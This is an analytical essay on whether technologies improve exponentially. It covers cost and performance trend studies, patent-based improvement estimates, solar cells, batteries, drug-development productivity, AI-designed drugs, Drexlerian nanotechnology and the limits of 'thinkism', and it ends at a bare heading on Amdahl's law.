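In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer. For each technology, they recorded the inflation-adjusted cost per unit over 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula to the data available up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later.

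The two best formulas were the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production because manufacturers learn by making more. An aircraft engineer proposed Wright's law in 1936. It forecast slightly better, but the two are hard to tell apart when production itself grows exponentially, as it did in almost every case. If cost falls as e^(−*mt*) and cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −*m*/*g*. With cost falling 10 percent a year and cumulative production growing 30 percent, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about a fifth.

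Whether costs fall with time or with production matters to anyone who expects slow industries to speed up. If they fall simply with time, steel will get cheaper at its usual pace whatever happens. If they fall with production, an industry that has already made billions of tonnes needs decades to double its cumulative output, and it will improve slowly unless demand soars. The data could not settle this because few of the technologies had shrinking production. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), led by the MIT engineer Christopher Magee, thought that Moore's law better described long-term progress across many designs, and that learning curves fitted a single design made in one factory.

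Nagy and colleagues found that information technology improved faster than other fields but followed the same kind of curve. They disagreed with Bill Gates, who had complained that exponential improvement was rare and that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Their finding supports Kurzweil's remark to More that other fields have a smaller but positive exponent.

Some technologies have not become cheaper over time. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared three sources of energy in *How predictable is technological progress?* After inflation, coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, and nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive since the early plants. The price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

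Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's plus a constant trend and a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the trend (negative if the technology improves) and *n* is the shock. Because shocks add up and do not fade, the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. Past trends are still useful under this model, but a smooth line extended fifty years ahead gives a false impression of precision.

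Both collections probably make exponential progress look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. Nagy and colleagues could include only products whose unit stayed the same for at least ten years, a requirement that aluminium and beer meet more easily than houses, roads or surgery.

### Magee's technology domains

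Magee began measuring rates of improvement in 2003 because, as he told MIT News, "There were a lot of things that weren't going as fast as Moore's Law". His group sorted technologies into domains, each defined by a function and the body of knowledge used to perform it, so batteries and flywheels belong to different domains even though both store energy. Benson and Magee (2015) write in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that a good metric for a domain reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They plotted the metric on a logarithmic scale and took the slope of the line as the rate of improvement.

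*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) reported that an exponential curve fitted all 28 of the technological domains it studied well, though never perfectly. The study used 71 metrics, and the rates of improvement ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017). That paper applied the method to corn, using field trials and yields stated in patents, and found a rate of 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year, in line with Smil.

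*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the data for the 28 domains and two more. The table shows a selection, with continuous rates like Smil's.

| Domain | Metric | Data | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | data rate × distance per dollar | 1988 to 2002 | 65.1 percent | 1.1 years |
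| Microprocessors | transistors per chip | 1972 to 2006 | 36.3 percent | 1.9 years |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × speed | 1926 to 1975 | 12.2 percent | 5.7 years |
| Solar cells | watts per dollar | 1968 to 2009 | 9.5 percent | 7.3 years |
| Wind turbines | watts per dollar | 1970 to 2011 | 9.2 percent | 7.5 years |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970 to 2004 | 7.0 percent | 9.9 years |
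| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896 to 2002 | 5.7 percent | 12 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881 to 1993 | 3.1 percent | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996 to 2015 | 1.2 percent | 58 years |

Many of these rates are well above Smil's, though still far below the rate for chips. They exceed Smil's partly because the group used only record-breaking values. If nobody breaks the record for thirty years, the method adds no new point and the line keeps its slope. The aircraft series ends in 1975, soon after the first jumbo jets. At 12.2 percent a year, passengers times speed would have risen about fiftyfold by 2007, when the Airbus A380 entered service, but the A380 carries less than twice as many people as the first jumbo jets, at about the same speed.

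Long plateaus are also relevant to Hall's claim that progress in energy stalled in the 1970s. The blog Nintil reviewed performance curves for energy technologies, including some that Magee had compiled, and found that some were levelling off but saw no general slowdown from that decade. Hall's figures measure how much energy people use, which can stay flat while technologies such as turbines improve, so Hall and Nintil could both be right.

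### Estimating every rate from patents

Thirty domains cover less than 15 percent of US patents, and nobody has recorded performance over time for much of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee therefore estimated improvement rates from patents in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020).

The researchers started with about 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The patent office had classified each one under both an American and an international system, and the researchers treated every overlap between an American class and an international class as a possible domain. Of roughly 284,000 overlaps, they kept those with at least 100 patents and more patents than chance would produce. This left 1,757 domains containing 97 percent of the patents.

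Next they measured how central each patent was. Patents cite earlier ones, so citations form paths from old inventions to new ones, and a central patent lies on many of these paths. Citation habits differ between fields and periods, so the researchers compared the real network with a thousand versions in which they randomly shuffled the citations within limits. They then ranked each patent from 0 to 1 against others granted the same year.

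To turn centrality into a rate of improvement, they used the 30 domains with measured rates. In these, domains with more central patents had improved faster, and Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounted for 64 percent of the variance. Apart from a small statistical correction, the fitted equation is

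rate = e^(6.217*X* − 4.974)

where *X* is the average centrality of a domain's patents. An average of 0.4 gives an improvement of 8 percent a year, 0.5 gives 15 percent and 0.6 gives 29 percent.

The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for the management of computer networks. (MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range of 2 to 216 percent.) The average is 19 percent, but a few very fast domains raise it. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and 82.7 percent by less than 25 percent. 201 domains, or 11 percent, improve faster than the 36.5 percent that the researchers give for microchips. All 20 of the fastest domains depend on software, and the slowest include candles, hammocks, coat hangers and trailer hitches.

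These estimates are the broadest evidence that computing is an exception, but the individual figures deserve little trust. The fastest technology measured until then had improved by 65 percent a year, so every estimate above that extrapolates beyond the equation's data. None of the 30 measured domains was software, and Singh and colleagues acknowledged that their software estimates exceed the measured progress of many algorithms.

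The method also seems to overestimate how fast slow technologies improve. In the data that Triulzi and Magee published, six domains had measured rates below 6 percent a year, and an earlier version of the patent method overestimated all six. It gave combustion engines 12.4 percent instead of 5.7, electric motors 7.7 instead of 3.1, and corn 4.8 instead of 1.2. If this error is common to slow technologies, they make up an even larger share of all technology than the estimates suggest. The researchers have since founded a company to sell such forecasts, which is another reason for an independent test.

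### Solar cells and batteries

Solar cells are the best-known case of fast improvement outside computing. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond put the average decline since 1980 at about 10 percent a year, and estimated only a 5 percent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By the end of 2024, wholesale modules sold for roughly 10 cents a watt, a fall of about 17 percent a year since 2013 even before adjusting for inflation. Part of this recent fall came from a glut, as Chinese manufacturers sold at a loss.

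The price of solar electricity has fallen less than the price of solar modules. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030. They estimated that large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for large new plants at 5.7 cents in 2020 and 4.3 cents in 2024, hardly changed from the year before. The cost fell, as forecast, but more slowly. Besides modules, builders must pay for land, frames, wiring, labour and loans, and these costs have fallen more slowly than the cost of the cells.

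A critic could argue that solar cells don't count because they are semiconductors, and Smil listed them among the products that the electronics revolution had improved. Batteries are a clearer example, since they store energy by chemical reactions and depend little on chips. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 to $108 in 2025. The price fell about 15 percent a year, halving roughly every four years.

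Whether batteries improve quickly depends on their use. The owner of a power grid cares mostly about price, while an aircraft designer cares about energy per kilogram, which rose by only 7 percent a year from 1970 to 2004. In his 2008 talk *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee argued against the idea that Moore's law came true because the chip industry believed in it. The other fields in his data improved exponentially without any famous prediction. He also asked whether a 1965 forecast that batteries would improve by 35 percent a year would have given us a hand-sized electric-car battery with a 300-mile range. He thought no prediction could have made batteries improve as fast as chips.

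### Which measure captures usefulness?

Estimates of the rate of improvement can differ several-fold depending on the metric. Smil found that indoor lighting improved by 2.6 percent a year, measured as light per watt across all the lamps people used. Triulzi and Magee found that incandescent bulbs improved by 4.5 percent a year, measured as light per dollar. They found that light-emitting diodes improved by 36.2 percent a year, about the same rate as chips, measured as light per lamp.

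Light-emitting diodes began as faint indicator lights, so for decades their rapid improvement only brought them closer to ordinary bulbs. A new method can improve extremely fast while the best available method improves slowly. Kurzweil's law describes a chain of S-curves in which new methods take over from old ones, so the rate for lighting as a whole is a better test of it than the rate for diodes alone.

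Smil's measure of travel, speed, has the opposite fault. It shows almost no progress since 1958, although flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed was about 1 in 350,000 per flight between 1968 and 1977, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is an improvement of nearly 8 percent a year over half a century. Most passengers would probably value this more than a somewhat faster plane.

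Crop yield is also a partial measure, since a farmer can raise it by using more fertiliser. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture compare all farm output with all inputs, including land, labour and chemicals, and estimate that productivity has grown about 1.5 percent a year since 1948. In this case the broader measure gives a slower rate than Smil's, so he did not exaggerate how slowly farming improves.

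Magee preferred metrics that divide what a device delivers by its cost or weight. He avoided metrics limited by natural resources because metrics without such limits show simpler patterns. That is reasonable for studying how engineers improve designs, but people who want to know how soon food or fuel will become cheap have to include the limits on land and ore. Much of the gap between his rates and Smil's comes from his avoiding resource-limited metrics.

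These percentages also don't measure benefit. Doubling the amount of corn feeds twice as many people, while doubling the number of transistors may only make a document open slightly sooner. In other cases, a doubling takes computers past the threshold for doing something new, such as recognising speech. A rate of 36 percent for chips against 2 percent for corn therefore doesn't mean that chips have improved people's lives 18 times as fast. Nagy and colleagues used cost per unit to make all their technologies comparable, but accepted that no single number can describe a technology's performance.

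### The growing effort behind steady progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Charles Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested Jones's theory that new ideas become harder to find. For each field, they calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then compared this number with the field's rate of improvement.

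"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) found that keeping transistor density doubling at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, an increase in research effort of almost 7 percent a year. In farming, the research effort devoted to improving corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster than before. The paper estimated that, across the US economy, the growth each researcher produces halves about every 13 years.

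These figures confirm Hanson's suspicion that chips had become harder to design. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip has required more work than the last. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971, because a 35 percent improvement today adds vastly more of them. But the percentages that Bloom and his co-authors used are the relevant measure for singularitarian forecasts, which are based on doublings. The exponential trend in chips continued because companies kept hiring researchers. Singularitarians can reply that machines able to do research would enormously increase the number of researchers.

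The amount of research does not explain why chips improved so much faster than corn. Magee compared research spending in different industries in 1965 and 2004. Spending on chips rose from $125 million to $28 billion, and their performance improved about 35 percent a year. Spending on turbines rose from $150 million to $9 billion, but their performance improved only 4 percent a year. Drug companies increased their spending even more than chip makers did, yet drugs improved less than 1 percent a year. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in estimated rates of improvement.

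Magee thought the technologies themselves explained more of the difference. Chips improve when engineers make their parts smaller, and the parts could shrink a long way before they approached the size of atoms. Wind turbines improve when engineers make them larger, but nobody can build one ten kilometres high. He also pointed to how easily engineers can divide a product into independent parts. In well-designed software, a programmer can replace one module and test it without disturbing the rest. In a jet engine, a change to one part alters the heat, weight and vibration that other parts must withstand, so engineers must retest the whole engine.

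## Can medicine and manufacturing be turned into information technologies?

Kurzweil's main answer to the critics is that a slow field can turn into an information technology, and begin to improve exponentially as computing does, when processing information becomes its central task. If he is right, past rates of improvement in drugs or steel are a poor guide to the next twenty years. Historical data alone can't refute this, but biologists have been turning parts of medicine into information processing for decades, so we can check how the results have changed.

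### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described three overlapping revolutions. In the first, genetics, people learn to treat biology as a program and rewrite it to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In the second, nanotechnology, they rebuild their bodies and the physical world molecule by molecule. Nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the blood, would fight infections, replace organs and let people eat whatever they like and stay thin. The third, which he considered the most important, was robotics, by which he mainly meant machines with at least human intelligence.

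Kurzweil updated the argument in a June 2024 essay for *The Economist*, in which AI drives the whole transformation. Bownds (2024), in *How AI will transform physical world*, reposted the text, calling it "wild-eyed speculations" but a fun read. Solar cells and the batteries they need have become far cheaper, but Kurzweil admitted that they still cost too much to replace coal and gas. He blamed the enormous number of possible chemical compounds, which people search slowly but AI can search in simulation. He argued that better materials would make solar energy almost free, and that cheap energy and robot labour would then make most goods cheap, including food. More computing power would also let researchers simulate proteins, then cells, then organs and finally the whole body.

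| Prediction | Year made | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobots scan the brain from the inside | 2005 | 2020s |
| Devices make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information | 2005 | 2020s |
| Medicine adds a year of life expectancy every year, for people with healthy habits who use the newest treatments | 2024 | 2029 to 2035 |
| Simulations replace clinical trials | 2024 | none given |
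| Food, clothing and cars become very cheap | 2024 | none given |

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

Kurzweil's favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and was due to take 15 years. After seven years, scientists had read about 1 percent of the genome, and critics thought the project was failing. Kurzweil replied that it was nearly finished, because 1 percent doubled seven times is more than 100 percent. The project ended in 2003, two years early.

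The cost of sequencing then fell even faster than the cost of computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of one human genome at $95 million in 2001 and about $525 in 2022, so it halved every 14 months on average. It fell fastest in the four years after October 2007, from about $7 million to under $8,000, as laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. After that it halved only about every 2.7 years.

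Drug development has instead become more expensive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar of research contributed about a hundred times as much to new drugs in 1950 as in 2010. Between 2001 and 2010, sequencing became roughly 3,000 times cheaper, while drug development continued to get more expensive.

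The physicist Richard Jones drew what he called an "anti-Kurzweilian" conclusion in *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. By 2010, the research cost of an average new drug had reached $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures. He calculated that if costs kept rising at the same rate, a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output by 2329, and medical progress would stop. He called the extrapolation ludicrous and meant it to be, but he considered the problem real.

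The number of approved drugs is a crude measure of medical progress because it counts a vaccine that protects billions of people the same as a pill that is slightly better than an old one. Companies also kept winning 20 to 30 approvals a year in the United States, and approvals per dollar fell because they spent far more on each. Even so, a hundredfold decline in approvals per dollar is too large to be explained by problems of counting.

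### Why faster tools did not produce more drugs

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first, which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that new drugs must compete with old ones that become cheap when their patents expire and work as well as ever. It is as if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, all the Beatles' records were free, and people never got bored with them. The second cause is that regulators demand more evidence after every scandal and rarely relax the rules later. The third is that companies that had earned good returns hired more people and spent more money without much regard for results.

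The fourth proposed cause, the "basic research–brute force" bias, is that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in patients. This cause bears most directly on Kurzweil's argument. Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related compounds at once, had raised the number of molecules a chemist could produce in a year by perhaps 800 times. Automated screening had cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein about tenfold. Both steps had become faster much as Kurzweil describes, but companies still won fewer approvals per dollar.

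Scannell's later explanation is that companies became good at testing many compounds but not at recognising the ones that would help people. In Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, he emphasises "predictive validity", which is how closely a laboratory test ranks drugs in the order that trials in patients would. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that the true quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve and that a laboratory test correlates with quality by a factor *r*. If a company tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the best score, the expected quality of its choice, in standard deviations above average, is

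*r* × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the average height of the best of *N* random draws from the curve. For 1,000 candidates *m* is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. With *r* at 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected quality from 1.6 to 1.9. Improving the test so that *r* is 0.6 has the same effect without testing any more.

The best tests also become less useful once they have led to good drugs. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found good drugs for these conditions decades ago. Those drugs are now cheap and leave little profit for a newcomer. Research has therefore moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the laboratory tests are poor. Companies have little reason to pay for better tests, because competitors can copy a new approach once an early trial publicly shows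 that it works. Companies can patent a new molecule, so they invest in chemistry instead.

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual drug approvals have roughly doubled since then, and productivity has risen modestly. Scannell attributes part of this improvement to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a rare disease, doctors can identify the right patients and researchers can build a good laboratory test. Cheap sequencing helped here, as Kurzweil would expect, but it has done much less for common diseases influenced by many genes. Each new drug also now has fewer eligible patients.

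### Proteins and AI-designed drugs

AI has since solved one of biology's hardest information problems, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. The AI company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaFold 2, to predict it from the order of the molecules in the chain. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for over 200 million proteins. Kurzweil says scientists had determined roughly 190,000 shapes until then.

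The shapes he says AlphaFold "discovered" are predictions of varying quality. On release, the institute that hosts the database rated about 35 percent as highly accurate and another 45 percent as good enough for many purposes. That is still a major advance, but Kurzweil goes much further in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, claiming that the shapes let researchers determine which medicines will work "one thousand times faster". A protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that sticks to it, but the chemist can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will make a sick person better.

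AlphaFold also had unusually good data, because laboratories had spent half a century determining protein shapes and adding them to a shared archive. Scannell considers the data on poorly treated diseases "lousy" by AI standards, since they come from the same laboratory tests that fail to predict results in patients. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*, but had not yet tested a drug in people.

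A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) finds that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. It also warns that companies describe drugs this way whether AI was used for one step or the whole process.

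| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | chose nine of about 100 candidates | conditional approval in China |
| Zasocitinib | psoriasis | helped to assess 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | lung scarring | proposed the target and the molecule | phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | severe asthma | optimised an antibody | phase 3 |
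| VRG50635 | ALS, a nerve disease | identified the candidate | failed in an early trial |

China approved an AI-assisted drug in September 2026. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that researchers first screened 49 billion compounds by a chemical method, leaving more than 100. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active in tests. The project took three and a half years from finding the candidate to completing the trials. AI clearly saved work, but the chemical method had already ruled out most of the compounds.

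Zasocitinib has the best evidence of benefit. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo, according to Takeda, which owns the drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a separate trial it cleared the skin completely in more than 35 percent of patients, over two and a half times the rate for an approved drug that acts on the same protein. But it is unclear whether this counts as a success for AI. Its inventors at Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with older physics-based simulations, and the company's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". They also chose a protein that other researchers had already linked to psoriasis, so AI helped to make a better molecule for a known target, a task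 that Scannell thinks companies already did well.

Rentosertib is a stronger test because AI chose the target too. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for animal safety tests, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The company's *AI Meets IPF* gives an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years in the industry. In the phase 2a trial that Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo.

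This is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and lasted 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* quotes the investigators calling for longer trials with more varied patients. A phase 3 trial of about 320 people began in September 2026, with results due in October 2029. Even if that trial succeeds, rentosertib will face the Beatles problem. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that two older drugs for the same disease have unpleasant side effects and limited benefits, but will soon lose their patents and become cheap.

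The evidence for AI drugs as a group is strongest in the earliest phase of clinical trials. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that they have done better than other drugs in phase 1 but that the advantage might not last. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as intended in the body, so better chemistry should help there first. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* is more hopeful, citing limited data in which 45 percent of drugs from AI-based companies advanced from phase 2, compared with 29 percent across the industry.

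If that difference is real and nothing else changes, it would yield about 55 percent more approved drugs per candidate entering trials, which would be very valuable to patients. But Eroom's law at its old rate would cancel that gain in less than six years, so AI would have to keep raising the success rate, or cut the cost of trials, to start anything like Moore's law in medicine.

### Simulated patients and the end of ageing

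Kurzweil expects simulation to remove the need for trials altogether. Companies have begun to try this on a small scale. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes how BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, gave reporters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. Five of its six forecasts were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that its maker expected to earn $5 billion a year. It wrongly predicted success for a drug against heart attacks and strokes.

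Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of skill. Even a good record would not yet support Kurzweil's claim. Forecasts that are right most of the time could help a company decide which drugs to test, which would save a lot of money because only about 12 percent of candidates win approval. But a doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug needs much more certainty. Kurzweil writes that making larger simulations accurate will take much more laboratory work, so they will still depend on experiments for some time.

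Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy manufacturing and medicine* objects that Kurzweil ignores the power of the FDA, which would have to let companies replace trials with simulations. One reader, a doctor, replied that the agency reviews most applications in about ten months. He wrote that without the later trials, he would not know what dose to prescribe or whether the drug worked. This seems the more basic difficulty, because a regulator's acceptance of simulations would not make them accurate.

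The prediction about ageing would require even more progress in medicine. Kurzweil uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which life expectancy rises by 12 months a year, so that getting older no longer increases a person's yearly chance of dying. He writes that Americans and Britons already gain six to seven weeks a year. Medicine would have to increase that gain about eightfold by 2035 at the latest. Six to seven weeks is too high for the United States, where life expectancy was 78.9 years in 2014 and 79.0 in 2024.

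Death rates lead to a similar conclusion. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. To keep that risk constant as people get older, medicine would have to halve the death rate at every age every eight years, a fall of about 8 percent a year. The age-adjusted American death rate fell by little more than 1 percent a year between 1960 and 2010.

Curing individual diseases would not be enough to reach escape velocity, because someone saved from one disease of old age soon faces another. Demographers estimate that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, so medicine would need a gain of that size every three years. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself, and no trial has yet shown that any drug does this in people.

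### Building goods from atoms

Manufacturing would fully become an information technology if a machine could build any object from a file and a supply of atoms. Drexler described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out their design in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny mechanical arms would position reactive molecules exactly and press them together so that they bonded where the design required. The arms could also build copies of themselves. In one of Drexler's examples, an assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so 36 doublings in ten hours produce about 69 billion assemblers. Goods would then cost little more than their raw materials and energy.

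Scientists disagreed sharply about whether this could work. Soft Machines' *If biology is so smart* records Jones's joke that *Nanosystems* was the *Lord of the Rings* of nanotechnology, because half its readers thought it was the best book ever written and the rest thought it was rubbish. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist and the best-known opponent, argued that the arms would be too fat to fit around a single reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins one piece at a time without such arms.

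In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (Jones, 2008) and on his blog, Jones accepted that cells prove molecular machines are possible, but argued that they work differently from Drexler's designs. At the nanometre scale, the random motion of molecules constantly shakes and bends every part, so gears would need to be extremely stiff to stay aligned. Surfaces also matter far more. About one atom in ten million lies on the surface of a diamond cube one centimetre wide, compared with about one in five for a cube five nanometres wide. Surface atoms have unused bonds, so they may rearrange, stick to other parts or react with anything nearby.

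Engineers could avoid some of these problems by working in a vacuum, but a nanobot inside a person has to work in warm salt water full of proteins. Cells make use of these conditions, with soft parts that find one another through random motion and stick together by design. Jones therefore expected medical nanobots to be more like biology than machinery.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who design nanobots on Drexler's principles, wrote a technical reply. Defenders of the idea argue that Jones criticised an early version and that engineering at this scale is different but not impossible. For example, capping a diamond surface with hydrogen ties up its loose bonds. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle also published calculations for a set of nine molecular tools that could build diamond atom by atom. Jones remained unconvinced. In Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, he pointed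 out that the immune system can make about a trillion different antibodies, while engineers aim for simplicity. A nanobot that hunted germs would need a comparable ability to recognise germs it had never encountered.

Advancing Technologies' *Rupturing nanotech rapture* (2014) defended Drexler by comparing his critics to those who laughed at the Human Genome Project when it had sequenced only 1 percent of the genome after seven years. The comparison fails because the project had a working method in its first year and knew how many letters of DNA it had to read, so only speed and cost had to improve. Nobody has yet built an assembler, so there is no measure of its performance that could double.

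In 1989, IBM scientists used a fine needle to arrange 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at a few degrees above absolute zero. In 2003, a Japanese group pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface by mechanical force and put another in its place. These experiments show that Drexler's basic operation is possible, but a gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a needle placing one a second would need more than a quadrillion years to assemble it. Without machines that copy themselves, the method can't make ordinary goods. The nanotechnology people can buy is mostly coatings, fine powders and ever smaller parts on chips. Jones, in *The future of nanotechnology*, classed it as "evolutionary" to distinguish it from Drexler's radical version.

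Kurzweil's 2024 essay relies less on assemblers and more on AI that finds new materials. He writes that a DeepMind program called GNoME raised the number of known stable inorganic compounds from about 20,000 to 421,000 overnight. Most of these compounds exist only as predictions. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A battery maker also has to produce a new material by the tonne and show that it survives years of charging.

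Food is harder still to reduce to information. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil promotes vertical farms, where computers control the light, water and nutrients for crops stacked indoors. Such farms can grow lettuce, which is mostly water, but staple crops need far more energy. A kilogram of wheat contains about 4 kilowatt-hours of food energy. If lamps and plants together turn 1 percent of the electricity into grain, a reasonable estimate, that kilogram takes 400 kilowatt-hours to grow. At 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the recent average for large solar plants, the electricity alone costs $17, while wheat sells for about 25 cents a kilogram. Electricity would have to become nearly 70 times cheaper to match the price of wheat grown in sunlight, and better software can do little to lower the price of electricity or the amount the crop needs.

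### When cheaper information helps

Kurzweil's answer works very well in some cases. When a child has an unexplained genetic disease, the doctor needs the child's genome sequence, so cheaper sequencing directly makes diagnosis cheaper. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are an even better example. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for a protein that the patient's own cells build, so a company can change the product by changing the sequence, without designing a new factory. Moderna finalised its vaccine's sequence within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020.

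Moderna could work so fast because researchers had spent years learning which protein of related viruses to use and how to hold it in the right shape. They had also found fatty particles that could carry mRNA into cells. By 2020 the only thing missing was information. Companies have the same technology for other diseases, but they can't design an Alzheimer's vaccine in a weekend, because nobody knows which protein it should encode.

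A field therefore speeds up like computing only if information processing is the step that limits its output. If another step is slower, a thousandfold gain in information processing just produces a backlog of candidates, compounds or designs. Even when information processing is the limit at first, speeding it up tends to make another step the limit. For example, once sequencing a genome costs a few hundred dollars, making it free saves only that amount, and the patient still needs a treatment.

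## Can faster thinking make up for slow experiments and construction?

In 2008 Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem quickly. In his essay *Thinkism*, he imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI in 2045, on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. He answered "not much". Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers. Biologists need experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks.

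Kelly was answering a singularitarian scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how to design proteins, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has parts that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. AlphaFold has since solved a related problem, predicting the shapes of natural proteins, but no nanomachine has followed. This suggests that much of the work comes after the problem that thinking can solve, though it doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow program.

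Kelly accepted that a highly intelligent AI would speed up science, but he went too far in claiming that physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" without a collider. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 through reasoning, which gave physicists something to look for, but they could not know whether it existed until they found it with a collider at CERN in 2012.

### Amdahl's law

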